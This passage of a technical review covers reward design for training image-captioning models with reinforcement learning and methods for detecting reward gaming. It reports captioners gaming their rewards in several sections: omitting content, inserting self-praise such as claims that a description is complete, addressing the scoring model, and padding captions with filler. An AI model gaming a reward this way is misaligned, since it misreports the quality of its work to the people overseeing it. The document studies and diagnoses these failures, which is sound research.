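| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

On OCRBench, rewarding correctness alone raised correctness by 1.2 points but lowered useful information by almost 10, which is consistent with the captioner gaming the reward by leaving things out. The combined reward improved all four figures, but across nine benchmarks it raised average correctness only from 70.19 to 70.57. The limit of five statements may be one reason, since a long caption can contain many more claims. The checker is also the model the captioner started from, so it may miss the captioner's mistakes, a problem also suspected in LLaVA-RLHF's first reward model.

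The researchers behind *VCap* argue that even a weak reference can train a strong captioner. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts and the reference mentions $m$ of them, chosen at random. If a caption gets $e$ facts wrong, the chance that none of these errors concerns a fact in the reference is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N - m - j}{N - j}$$

If the reference contains $m = 5$ of the image's $N = 20$ facts, a single error goes undetected with probability 15/20 = 0.75, and two errors both go undetected with probability 0.55. A longer reference detects more errors. But for any reference with at least one fact, the chance that no error is detected is highest when the caption has none, and a similar formula for completeness is highest when the caption includes all $N$ facts. A short reference therefore slows training but doesn't change which caption is best.

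Real references aren't random samples, though, because they favour prominent objects. Captioners tend to invent plausible background details, so errors probably go undetected more often than the formula implies. The judge can reduce this problem by also checking the caption's claims directly against the image, as it is instructed to do.

The first references came from the untrained captioner itself, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers then removed parts of the reward in turn and tested the results on CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions.

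| Reward | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.30 | 76.25 |
| Full reward | 73.95 | 81.48 |
| Without the reference | 70.24 | 76.27 |
| Without the image | 73.77 | 81.37 |
| Without the correctness mark | 73.34 | 76.03 |
| Without the completeness mark | 72.94 | 80.98 |

Removing the reference eliminated the gains, while removing the image made almost no difference. The researchers take this as evidence that the reference locates the facts to check. On this benchmark, then, the reward works nearly as well when it only compares the two texts. This may be because a captioner that invents a detail in one caption often contradicts it in another, so disagreement between the two suggests an error. The image mattered more on DeCapBench, where the average of precision and recall was 71.66 without it, compared with 73.32 for the full reward and 69.17 before training.

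A second round of training, with references from the first trained captioner, raised factuality on CapMAS to 86.42. Annotators then checked suspected errors in five models' captions of 500 images. They confirmed 4,137 omissions and 494 false claims for the *VCap* captioner, compared with 7,997 and 996 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. However, *VCap*'s captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 372 for GPT-5.4. Longer text also makes room for a form of gaming that the judge is instructed to penalise, in which captions include self-praise such as "all elements have been described".

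### Pairs that teach length or denial

Preference pairs built around checked objects can also train a captioner to behave in the wrong way. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluVL-DPO, which is meant to stop vision-language models from accepting false assumptions in a question, such as "What colour is the chair?" when there is no chair. An object detector helps establish what is in each image. The researchers then get a more faithful answer by adding a correct hint about which objects are present to the model's instructions, and a hallucinated answer by adding an incorrect hint.

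If only one answer in a pair comes from a hinted prompt, the two can differ in length as well as truth. For image descriptions, the trained model then tends to write very short or very long text. The researchers added two other ways of building pairs:

- **Hints on both sides:** the preferred description comes from a correct hint and the rejected one from an incorrect hint, which keeps their lengths similar.
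- **A false sentence:** the model writes a description, and the researchers replace one sentence, usually a late one, with the start of a claim about an absent object. The model completes the text from there.

The final training set draws its descriptions equally from the original method and these two. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the share of captions naming an absent object from 53% to 12%. The model also rejected 83.5% of the false assumptions in the researchers' own test, up from 5.9%.

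But it became too ready to deny that objects were present. On another test, where the questions correctly assumed that an object was present, the original model accepted the assumption every time and the trained model only 75.5% of the time. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the acceptance rate fell from 88.0% to 75.3%. Denying more objects, including some that are there, is the question-answering counterpart of saying less in a caption.

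### When the checker is wrong

All these methods depend on a model that can make mistakes. For *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's claim labels and found 87% correct. They reviewed only labels Gemini had already produced, so the audit doesn't estimate how many errors Gemini overlooked.

Even a checker with 87% accuracy can raise many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose 5 claims in 100 are false, and the checker is right about 87% of the true claims and 87% of the false ones. It flags about 4 of the 5 false claims and about 12 of the 95 true ones, so roughly three in four flags are wrong. If these mistakes are random, training still works, but more slowly, because true claims still receive a higher average reward than false ones. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because the captioner can learn to exploit them.

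FeedQuill combines the verdicts of several models, which helps when they make different mistakes. Even strong models can differ considerably. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro counted errors in the same 480 captions, using human captions as references, the rank correlation between their counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions. Without references, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.28. The *VCap* reward agreed with human rankings on 61.1% of caption pairs, even with ties counted as agreement.

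The two judges also agreed less about captions from the trained models. Their correlation on hallucinations fell from 0.65 before reinforcement learning to about 0.45 after training with either the relative or the actor-only reward. The researchers suggest that training removed the obvious errors and left subtle ones, which are harder to judge. That is plausible, but the correlation would also fall if the captioner had learned to make mistakes that Gemini misses and GPT-5.2 catches. Gemini supplied the reward during training and counted the errors afterwards, so its counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers stopped every run at 200 steps because performance declined after that, so checking claims one by one had not removed the risk of over-optimisation.

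## Combining accuracy, usefulness and good prose in one reward

A reward based on checking claims against the image does little to encourage good prose. A caption made of forty short, true, disconnected statements can score highly on precision and recall but be unpleasant to listen to. Researchers had already seen an extreme form of this problem when they trained captioners only on a similarity score between image and text.

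### Captioners trained only to match the image

CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore, turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. It needs no reference captions, which made it attractive as a reward. But its score depends mostly on which things the text mentions and changes fairly little when the words are reordered.

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) used self-critical training to compare several rewards on MSCOCO photographs. In the table, PAC-S is a version of CLIPScore tuned on cleaner captions, and Self-Cap is the paper's own method.

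| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 |

Within a few training steps, the captioners learned to raise the similarity score by filling captions with relevant words. One trained on PAC-S described a lamb as "in the background of the background area area".

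Self-Cap uses these broken captions as training data. A captioner damaged by CLIPScore and another damaged by PAC-S each write a caption for every photograph. The researchers then retrain CLIP to match each photograph with its human caption and to reject both the broken captions and captions of other photographs. They use the retrained network as the reward for a new captioner. For the same photograph as before, the new captioner wrote that three sheep were grazing in a grassy field and that one was looking at the camera.

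Real failures were much better training examples than invented ones. When Moratelli and colleagues created errors by repeating, deleting, swapping or replacing words in human captions, the resulting captioner reached a CIDEr score of only 41.2. Presumably the invented errors left out some kinds of mistakes that captioners actually make.

Self-Cap's CIDEr score is still well below that of the imitation-only captioner. Some of the gap reflects the extra detail in Self-Cap's captions, since CIDEr gives higher scores to typical wording. CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 47.1% of Self-Cap's captions and 24.8% of the imitation-only ones. This comparison is biased towards Self-Cap, however, because its reward is a retrained copy of CLIP.

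Training has to reward fluency somehow, or the captioner may become less fluent. But a fluency score doesn't depend on the image, so it can rise while accuracy falls.

### Captions that have to answer questions

One way to avoid judging prose at all is to reward a caption for being useful. Xing and colleagues, whose captioner had collapsed to ":description" under a general reward model, designed CapRL on this principle. Its reward works as follows:

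1. Strong vision-language models write multiple-choice questions about an image, and a filter removes questions that a model could answer without it.
2. The captioner describes the image.
3. A language model that can't see the image answers a sample of the questions from the caption alone, with the options shuffled each time.
4. The share of correct answers is the reward.

If a question is about the colour of a frisbee, the caption has to mention that it is red. CaptionQA, a public benchmark, tests captions in a similar way, so captioners trained with this reward have an advantage on it.

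The reward doesn't directly penalise false details that no question covers, the same weakness Tang and colleagues found in their question-based reward. It also doesn't penalise clumsy writing, as long as the language model can extract the answers. A captioning model can therefore score well by writing a long list of what is in the image.

*CapRL++* (June 2026), by Xing and colleagues, adds a reward for staying within a length limit. A caption of up to 2,048 tokens earns the full reward, which then falls linearly to zero at 3,072 tokens. Like the length penalty for audio captions, it works in one direction only, so short captions lose nothing. CapRL's 3-billion-parameter captioner averages about 400 tokens on CapArena's images, and a caption could be five times that length and still earn the full reward, so the limit should prevent runaway text but not ordinary wordiness.

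CapRL++ also extends the method to video. Some of its questions are about when an event happens, such as "At what timestamp does the man first open the blue door?" A separate format reward gives up to half a point in proportion to the share of valid timestamps (those where the event doesn't end before it starts), and another half point if the events are in chronological order. A caption with four valid timestamps out of five, all in order, earns 0.9. The format reward doesn't check whether the man opened the door at the stated time, so accurate timing depends on the questions. Training begins with images and moves on to short clips, most under 30 seconds.

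### A checklist for each image

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the questions with a rubric, a list of requirements for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares their captions with one from the captioner before training. Gemini treats a fact as established if at least three of the five models mention it, then writes a pass-or-fail criterion for each established fact that the captioner missed or got wrong. In one example, the captioner has to mention that the writing on a cake reads "24 CARROT CAKE".

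Each criterion has a weight of 3 if failing it is critical, 2 if failing it leaves an important gap, and 1 if it is a matter of polish. The reward is the total weight of the criteria a caption meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With one criterion of each weight, a caption that fails only the one on polish earns 5/6, or about 0.83.

The expensive models run only once per image, so writing rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628. During training, a small text-only model checks captions against the rubrics. It has no access to the image, so it can't verify details the rubrics don't cover. The rubrics also target the faults the captioner had before training and don't change as it develops new ones.

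In one experiment, a captioner clearly gamed its reward. For comparison, the researchers had trained this 3-billion-parameter model on scores from 0 to 10, given by a judge model that saw the image and a reference caption. Instead of describing the image, it learned to write statements such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." Its captions beat the untrained model's in only 7.8% of comparisons. The researchers also found that CapRL's captioner often ended by stating that its description would give "a pure text model" enough information to answer questions about the image, apparently because it had learned to address the model used to score it.

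After training with rubrics, the same 3-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 68.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which was told to ignore length, grammar and writing style. Its win rate against captions refined from human experts' descriptions rose from 34.0% to 42.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version's win rate against the expert captions rose from 54.0% to 67.4%.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the rubrics with four fixed criteria that mostly concern prose: clarity and fluency, conciseness, no self-praise, and coherence with informativeness. After training, the captioner won 55.6% of comparisons with its untrained version, but only 32.8% against the expert captions, slightly less than before training. They take this as evidence that criteria should be specific to each image. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image-specific criteria,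 because none of the fixed criteria covers accuracy.

Some of RubiCap's smaller design choices are harder to assess because the final configuration's win rate against the untrained model varies from 66.4% to 69.0% across several of these experiments. Giving every criterion the same weight produced a win rate of 64.0%, so the severity weights may help only a little.

GPT-5.4 also ranked captions with their sources hidden, and put RubiCap's 7-billion-parameter captioner first more often than models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Three other judge models gave the same result. In a separate human study, recruited experts compared captions in pairs, and RubiCap-7B had the highest Elo score and the highest share of wins. The human result matters more than the agreement among the judge models, which may share the same biases. But it measures overall preference, so it can't show how much of the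 advantage came from accuracy.

### Where long captions go wrong

All these rewards treat a caption as a whole. Hu and colleagues asked where in a caption the quality drops. They split captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with a list of facts from a detailed human description. A sentence counts as supported if it correctly states at least one listed fact, and as contradicted if it conflicts with the list and states no listed fact correctly. The table averages the results over the six models, giving more weight to sentences about visual detail.

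| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

False detail is most common in the middle of a caption, where captioners move from the main subject to finer points. Near the end, they more often write sentences that match nothing on the list. Some of these sentences give true details that the human writer left out. But when two volunteers examined a sample from one captioner, they found that 88% were filler, such as remarks about a pleasant atmosphere.

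PAGER, the researchers' training method, rewards coverage of the listed facts and adds separate incentives for the two weak parts of a caption, its middle and end. A correct fact adds 1 point and a contradicted one subtracts 0.5, with both weighted by the type of fact. PAGER also gives a bonus for correct fine details in the middle half, and penalises generic sentences in the last quarter and excessive length. Under the coverage reward alone, a guess about a listed fact raises the expected score if it is more than one-third likely to be right, and false claims about anything not on the list go unpenalised.

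The next table shows the effect on Qwen3-VL-4B, this time with every sentence weighted equally. The first column of figures is the percentage-point rise in the share of contradicted sentences from the first quarter to the middle.

| Training | Rise in the middle | Last quarter: supported | Last quarter: contradicted | Last quarter: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
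| PAGER | 3.6 | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| Without the middle bonus | 10.3 | 41.8% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| Without the penalty for generic endings | 3.9 | 37.4% | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| One weight that rises towards the end | 3.7 | 40.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% |

In the last row, a single incentive to say more near the end reduced filler further than PAGER did, but false claims replaced some of the filler.

In a blind vote, five volunteers each ranked three captions for each of 100 images. They ranked PAGER's caption first 389 times out of 500, CapRL's 91 times and that of a captioner trained by imitation 20 times. All five preferred PAGER overall. They praised its captions for fuller coverage but criticised their occasional formulaic phrasing. The volunteers were unpaid and came from the researchers' personal circle, so the vote is weaker evidence than its margin suggests. On DCScore, which checks claims,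 CapRL scored higher than PAGER on both test sets (0.552 vs 0.526 and 0.524 vs 0.502).

PAGER didn't eliminate commentary at the end of captions either. In a published example, its description of an arcade machine ends with "All visible text is legible and transcribed as shown."

### BalCapRL's three rewards

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, Apple, May 2026) rewards accuracy, coverage and prose separately. It starts from the observation that earlier methods improved captions by one standard but often made them worse by another. (FeedQuill's first author is a different Ye.)

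A judge model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, splits each caption into claims and produces three scores:

- **Precision:** the share of claims that are both true and *pointable*, meaning that they refer to something a person could point to in the image.
- **Recall:** the share of facts in a reference caption that the new caption covers. GPT-5-mini wrote the references.
- **Language:** the average of marks for clarity, fluency and coherence, regardless of whether the caption is true.

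The pointing rule accepts "a red door", "on the left" and "sign reads STOP", but rejects "adds depth", "inviting the viewer" and "happy". Rejected claims still count towards the total, so they lower precision.

Suppose six of a caption's eight claims are true, so its precision is 0.75. The captioner then adds eight remarks about balance, mood and atmosphere. If the judge accepts them as true, precision rises to 14/16, or 0.88, although the remarks add no information about the image. Under the pointing rule, precision falls to 6/16, or 0.38.

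### Separate normalisation

Ordinary GRPO would add up the three scores for each caption and then compare the totals within a group. The reward with the widest spread would have the most influence. BalCapRL normalises each reward first. If $p_j$, $r_j$ and $l_j$ are the precision, recall and language scores of caption $j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = w_p\,\frac{p_j - \bar{p}}{\sigma_p} + w_r\,\frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r} + w_l\,\frac{l_j - \bar{l}}{\sigma_l}$$

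where the bars are averages over the captions of one image, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward within that group, and each $w$ is a weight. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch.

Here is an invented example with three captions and only two rewards, equally weighted, before the final rescaling.

| Caption | Precision | Language | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
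|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but clumsy | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1.22 | 0 |
| In between | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished but less accurate | 0.82 | 0.90 | +1.22 | 0 |

Training favours the polished caption if the scores are simply added, because the language scores differ more than the precision scores. Normalising each score separately gives the loss of precision as much influence as the gain in style.

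Ye and colleagues justify the method by proving that ordinary GRPO can't distinguish between two captions with the same total reward. That is true, but BalCapRL also combines each caption's rewards into one number. In practice, it differs from ordinary GRPO by making each reward's weight depend on how much that reward varies within the group. Tiny differences in fluency can therefore count for a lot, as small differences in the total do under ordinary GRPO.

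The weights still matter. BalCapRL's main runs use 0.1 for precision and 0.3 for each of the other two rewards. With those precision and language weights, the polished caption in the example would again score higher.

### Removing one part at a time

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the full reward, then left out one component in each further run. In these tests, all the components had equal weight. The CapArena scores come from a judge model, not from people.

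| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Without separate normalisation | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

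The run without the precision reward is the clearest example here of training that favours fluent text over accurate text. The captioner learned to cover the reference and write well, with no direct penalty for false claims. Its CapArena score rose from −34.0 to −13.8, nearly as high as with the full reward, while DCScore fell from 43.3 to 41.2. CaptionQA also rose, by 3.6 points, so a developer who looked only at CapArena and CaptionQA would have seen no reason to include a precision reward.

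CapArena's judge ranks existing models almost as people do, but none of those models had been trained in this way. The result therefore shows that a judge can agree well with people about one set of captioners and still miss a loss of accuracy in another, but not that people would also prefer the less accurate captions.

A small weight on precision produced most of the gain in DCScore. With the other two weights fixed at 0.3, raising the precision weight from 0 to 0.1 increased DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8. Raising it further, to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, gave scores between 52.0 and 52.8.

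Removing the language reward had the opposite effect. DCScore and CaptionQA were slightly higher than with the full reward, but captions grew to an average of 375 tokens and CapArena fell to −51.0. Neither DCScore nor CaptionQA measures whether prose is tedious. BalCapRL applies its length limit through the language reward, so this run removed the limit too, and the fall in CapArena can't be attributed to worse sentences alone.

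Without the pointing rule, every score fell below its starting value. For a photograph of three stone blocks, the captioner wrote that they were "positioned in a way that creates a sense of balance and harmony", and most of its long caption was in this style. Such remarks are hard to call false and easy to write fluently, so they improve both precision and language scores. The version trained with the rule described each block's shape, cracks and position, though it also ended with a remark about beauty and historical significance. The CapArena judge did not favour good prose in this case, and it rejected empty captions much more firmly than inaccurate ones.

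Rewarding recall made surprisingly little difference in BalCapRL, whereas FeedQuill's captioner improved greatly only when its reward covered both precision and richness. BalCapRL's length limit may explain this. If a caption has to be reasonably long, and filler lowers precision, the captioner has to include true details even without a reward for coverage. A recall reward based on weak references can also do harm. When the references were the older captions that came with the training images, DCScore was 46.8, lower than with no recall reward.

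Small differences in CapArena score deserve little attention. The captioner with the full reward appears twice in the published results with the same DCScore and average length, but its CapArena score is −12.0 in one place and −19.0 in the other. The falls to −51.0 and below are far larger than this 7-point discrepancy, but the 1.8-point gap between −12.0 with precision and −13.8 without it is smaller.

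### A limit on both short and long captions

BalCapRL sets a caption's language score to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as its reference. For a 200-token reference, a caption can have between 100 and 400 tokens without losing its language reward.

Within these limits, the rule treats all lengths the same. The researchers did not want to pull the captioner towards the reference's length early in training, before it had explored other ways of writing. They tested several limits on the same 3-billion-parameter model.

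| Accepted length, relative to the reference | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Up to 3 times | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 3 times | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| 0.5 to 4 times | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |

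An upper limit on caption length had almost no effect on its own, because the captions were already getting shorter. With no length limits, they averaged 81 tokens after training, down from 131 before. Ye and colleagues suggest that the captioner was avoiding mistakes by writing less. The language reward may have contributed, since its instructions penalise overloaded sentences and unnecessary detail. That would also help explain why captions grew so much in the run without that reward.

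Raising the upper length limit from 2 to 3 times the reference slightly improved DCScore and CaptionQA, but the CapArena score collapsed even though the language reward remained. The judge doesn't appear to mark captions down for length alone, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 362 tokens on the same test and scores 79.8. A small captioner can probably produce far fewer accurate, interesting details than a large one, so the best limit likely depends on the model.

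### Gains that depend on the test

The table compares the main runs, which used the smaller weight on precision, with CapRL and RubiCap. All three trained captioners started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and Ye and colleagues ran the tests.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
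| RubiCap-3B | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL-3B | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL-3B gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA, the test closest to its reward, and lost 16.6 on CapArena. Its captions were about three times as long as the original model's. BalCapRL improved on all three tests but gained less than half as much on CaptionQA. CapRL's trade-off might be better for captions used only as input to another language model.

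The size of these effects also depends on the images and how the models are compared. In Huang and colleagues' tests, CapRL-3B beat the original model in 59.4% of comparisons on one set of images and 45.4% on another. RubiCap-3B won more than two-thirds of its comparisons with the original model in those tests, but gained only 4.5 points on CapArena in the table above.

BalCapRL also improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all three tests. Using GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4o-mini as the training judge raised that model's CapArena score from 28.5 to 41.7, but its DCScore only from 53.4 to 54.2. The stronger judge made almost no difference for the smaller model.

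### Things nobody can point to

The pointing rule undervalues reasonable inferences, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody can point to waiting in an image, but a row of people in front of a counter is good evidence that they are waiting to be served. A blind reader would probably rather hear that than a list of where each person is standing. Under the strict rule, such a claim may lower precision even if it is right, and it can improve recall only if the reference caption includes it.

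For evaluation, Ye and colleagues use a looser rule that also accepts a claim if a person could point to visible evidence for it. A wedding dress and veil support "the person is a bride", but "the person feels proud" still fails. This seems a better standard for captions, but it relies on the judge to tell sound inferences from plausible guesses. The captioners were also trained under the stricter rule.

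The evaluation score also combines the three measures differently, using their harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. A caption with 0.9 for recall, 0.9 for language and 0.3 for precision would have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. BalCapRL's training reward is a weighted sum, so a large enough improvement in prose can make up for a false claim.

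## How to detect that a captioner is gaming its reward

The reward rises during training whether the captioner is improving or gaming it, so a developer needs other measurements to tell which is happening. The ones that take the least work come before training, while a faulty reward model is still easy to replace.

### Swapping the image

If a scorer judges captions by the image, its score should fall sharply when an unrelated image replaces the right one. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran this test on 26 judge models. Each judge marked an answer about an image from 1 to 10, then marked the same answer with an unrelated image or a black one. If the mark goes from $y$ to $\hat{y}$, the share of the possible fall is

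$$\frac{\max(0,\; y - \hat{y})}{y - 1}$$

A drop from 9 to 3 is 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%. The table gives averages for some of the judges.

| Judge | Unrelated image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 62.2% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.0% | 4.9% |

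GPT-5.1 deducted less than a third of the available points when the answer described a different picture. Because the tasks cover much more than captioning and scores depend on the prompt, a developer should repeat the test with captions and the exact prompt used for the reward.

Reward models trained on preference pairs need a slightly different test, because their scores for different images aren't comparable. The solution is to use two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with their captions, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and score all four combinations:

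$$\big[r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_1, y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_2, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big]$$

A constant added to every score for one image cancels within a bracket, and a fixed bonus for a caption's wording cancels between the brackets. The remainder is what the images contribute. Here are some invented scores:

| | Kitchen caption | Beach caption |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen photograph | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Beach photograph | 1.4 | 2.9 |

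The result is (2.0 − 2.6) − (1.4 − 2.9) = 0.9, so this reward model does use the images. But it scores the beach caption higher even for the kitchen photograph, because that caption's wording raises the score more than the mismatch with the photograph lowers it.

### Changing one detail

A reward model can pass an image-swap test just by matching topics. Caption pairs that differ in one fact, described earlier as training data, are a harder test. The reward model should score the human-checked caption higher than its altered copy.

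Language models can write the altered captions. In one prompt, *BEiTScore* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to change only the spatial relations in a caption, keep its structure and fluency, and answer "False" if that is impossible. In another, it instructs GPT-4o to swap the roles of subject and object but also to make the result "incoherent", so a scorer could reject some of those captions without using the image. If a text-only model, as in the image-removal test, ranks the pairs well above chance, the edits have left such clues in the text and need more work.

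Results should be reported separately for each type of error, since a good average can hide failures on counts or positions. Small tests are also noisy. With 300 pairs, random guessing usually scores between 44% and 56%.

The opposite test is to make a change that shouldn't affect the score. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) examines automatic caption scorers that use no reference captions. Flipping or slightly rotating an image, moving an object, or adding adjectives about culture or wealth shifted their scores, although human annotators still accepted the captions as correct. The shifts were large enough to reorder captioners with similar scores. If a harmless rotation changes a reward model's score as much as a false colour does, the score is a poor guide to whether the caption gets the colour right.

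### Matching pairs for length and detail

To test for length bias, a developer needs pairs in which the true caption is shorter and pairs in which it is longer, with accuracy measured separately for each group. A model that always picks the longer caption scores 50% on a balanced set, the same as guessing, but it scores 0% on the pairs where the true caption is shorter and 100% on the others.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built 1,610 pairs for this purpose. Some contrast a short, correct answer with a long, persuasive but wrong one. Most of the questions require reasoning, but the same design would work for captions.

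Equal length doesn't remove the whole problem. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, without seeing the image, decide which of two answers was more informative. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, and on 26.3% of the pairs where they didn't. Its overall accuracy was 66.5% because the second group made up only 32% of the test. With equal groups, it would have been about 56%.

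That 59-point gap shrank to 44.6 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. For three other judges, the gap after matching for length was between 33.7 and 40.2 points. GPT-4o's gap may be somewhat exaggerated because GPT-4o also sorted the answers into groups, but this can't explain the large gaps for the other judges.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point. Yet judges often answered correctly when Zou and colleagues asked them the question directly. They could detect the error but gave it too little weight when comparing answers. When GPT-4o first wrote a corrected version of both answers and then compared each answer with it, its accuracy on the second group rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

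### What the public benchmarks show

Several benchmarks test reward models on pairs with known labels. For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 pairs, 749 of which concern hallucination. To find difficult hallucination pairs, they took existing preference data (POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V) and kept the pairs that four small vision-language models all misjudged. People then removed the ambiguous ones. Of the 895 classified errors, 59% were about whether an object was present, 21% about recognition and only 7% about counting.

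The next table gives accuracy on the hallucination pairs. Most of the figures come from *Learning What Matters* (2026). The R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM figures come from *Rationale Matters* (2026), which introduces Proxy-GRM.

| Model | Hallucination pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.5% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8% |
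| R1-Reward | 85.7% |
| Proxy-GRM | 93.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, which checked claims in BalCapRL's main experiments, does worse than guessing on this benchmark. But the benchmark consists of pairs that mislead small models, and checking one claim is probably easier than comparing two long answers, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

There is also reason to be somewhat cautious about the high scores. Chen and colleagues found samples from POVID and RLAIF-V in VL-RewardBench and removed those samples from their own training data. A reward model trained on the full datasets may already have seen some of the answers. It could also have learned to recognise the traces that POVID's artificial errors leave in the text, which small models without that training wouldn't have filtered out.

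*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 expert-labelled pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The best models scored 72% in early 2025, and Proxy-GRM had reached 85.6% by March 2026. No category is specifically about hallucination, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model judges captions.

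Li, Fan and colleagues show that reward models with similar scores on a broad benchmark can differ more in how well they detect hallucinations. They trained two small scoring layers on separate sets of edited captions, divided by how much the edit changed CLIP's output. The layers scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

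The same researchers used scoring layers to choose the best of 16 captions written by one captioner. Captions chosen by layers trained on edited captions had a hallucination rate no lower than that of the captioner's most probable captions, although a perfect selector would have reduced the rate to between 6% and 9%. A layer trained on that captioner's own outputs reduced the rate by 5.1 percentage points, but its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier layers.

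This seems to contradict Li, Wei and colleagues, who found a correlation above 0.9 between a model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench and how well it selects answers. But they measured selection on exam questions with one right answer, and their judge models varied greatly in ability. For captions, a developer should test how well the reward model picks among captions sampled from the captioner it will be used to train.

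Newer benchmarks get closer to this. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) includes image and video tests in which the reward model has to pick the best of four responses. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) uses MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has a measure that gives credit for a prompt only if the model ranks every pair of responses correctly, but the benchmark has just 170 samples. *Omni-Reward* (2025) extends testing to audio and 3D and states the criterion for each comparison, so testers can assess accuracy separately from style.

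### Plotting the reward against an independent judgement

Once training starts, the most useful graph shows both the proxy reward and a judgement of quality that isn't used in training. If the reward keeps rising but the judged quality doesn't, over-optimisation has probably begun, as it did around step 240 in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment.

Yao and colleagues found that the reward and an independent judge model's scores diverged more in their smallest model when the reward favoured refusing questions about images. The reward rose throughout, while the judge's scores fell by an average of 0.98 on a ten-point scale. In another experiment, a reward for the format of answers about charts rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

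The developer sets aside some images before training and saves a copy of the captioner at regular intervals during training. Each copy captions those images, and raters compare its captions with the starting captioner's without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 points either way, so a drop from 64% to 60% between two copies could be chance. A larger or longer decline is needed to show that quality is falling.

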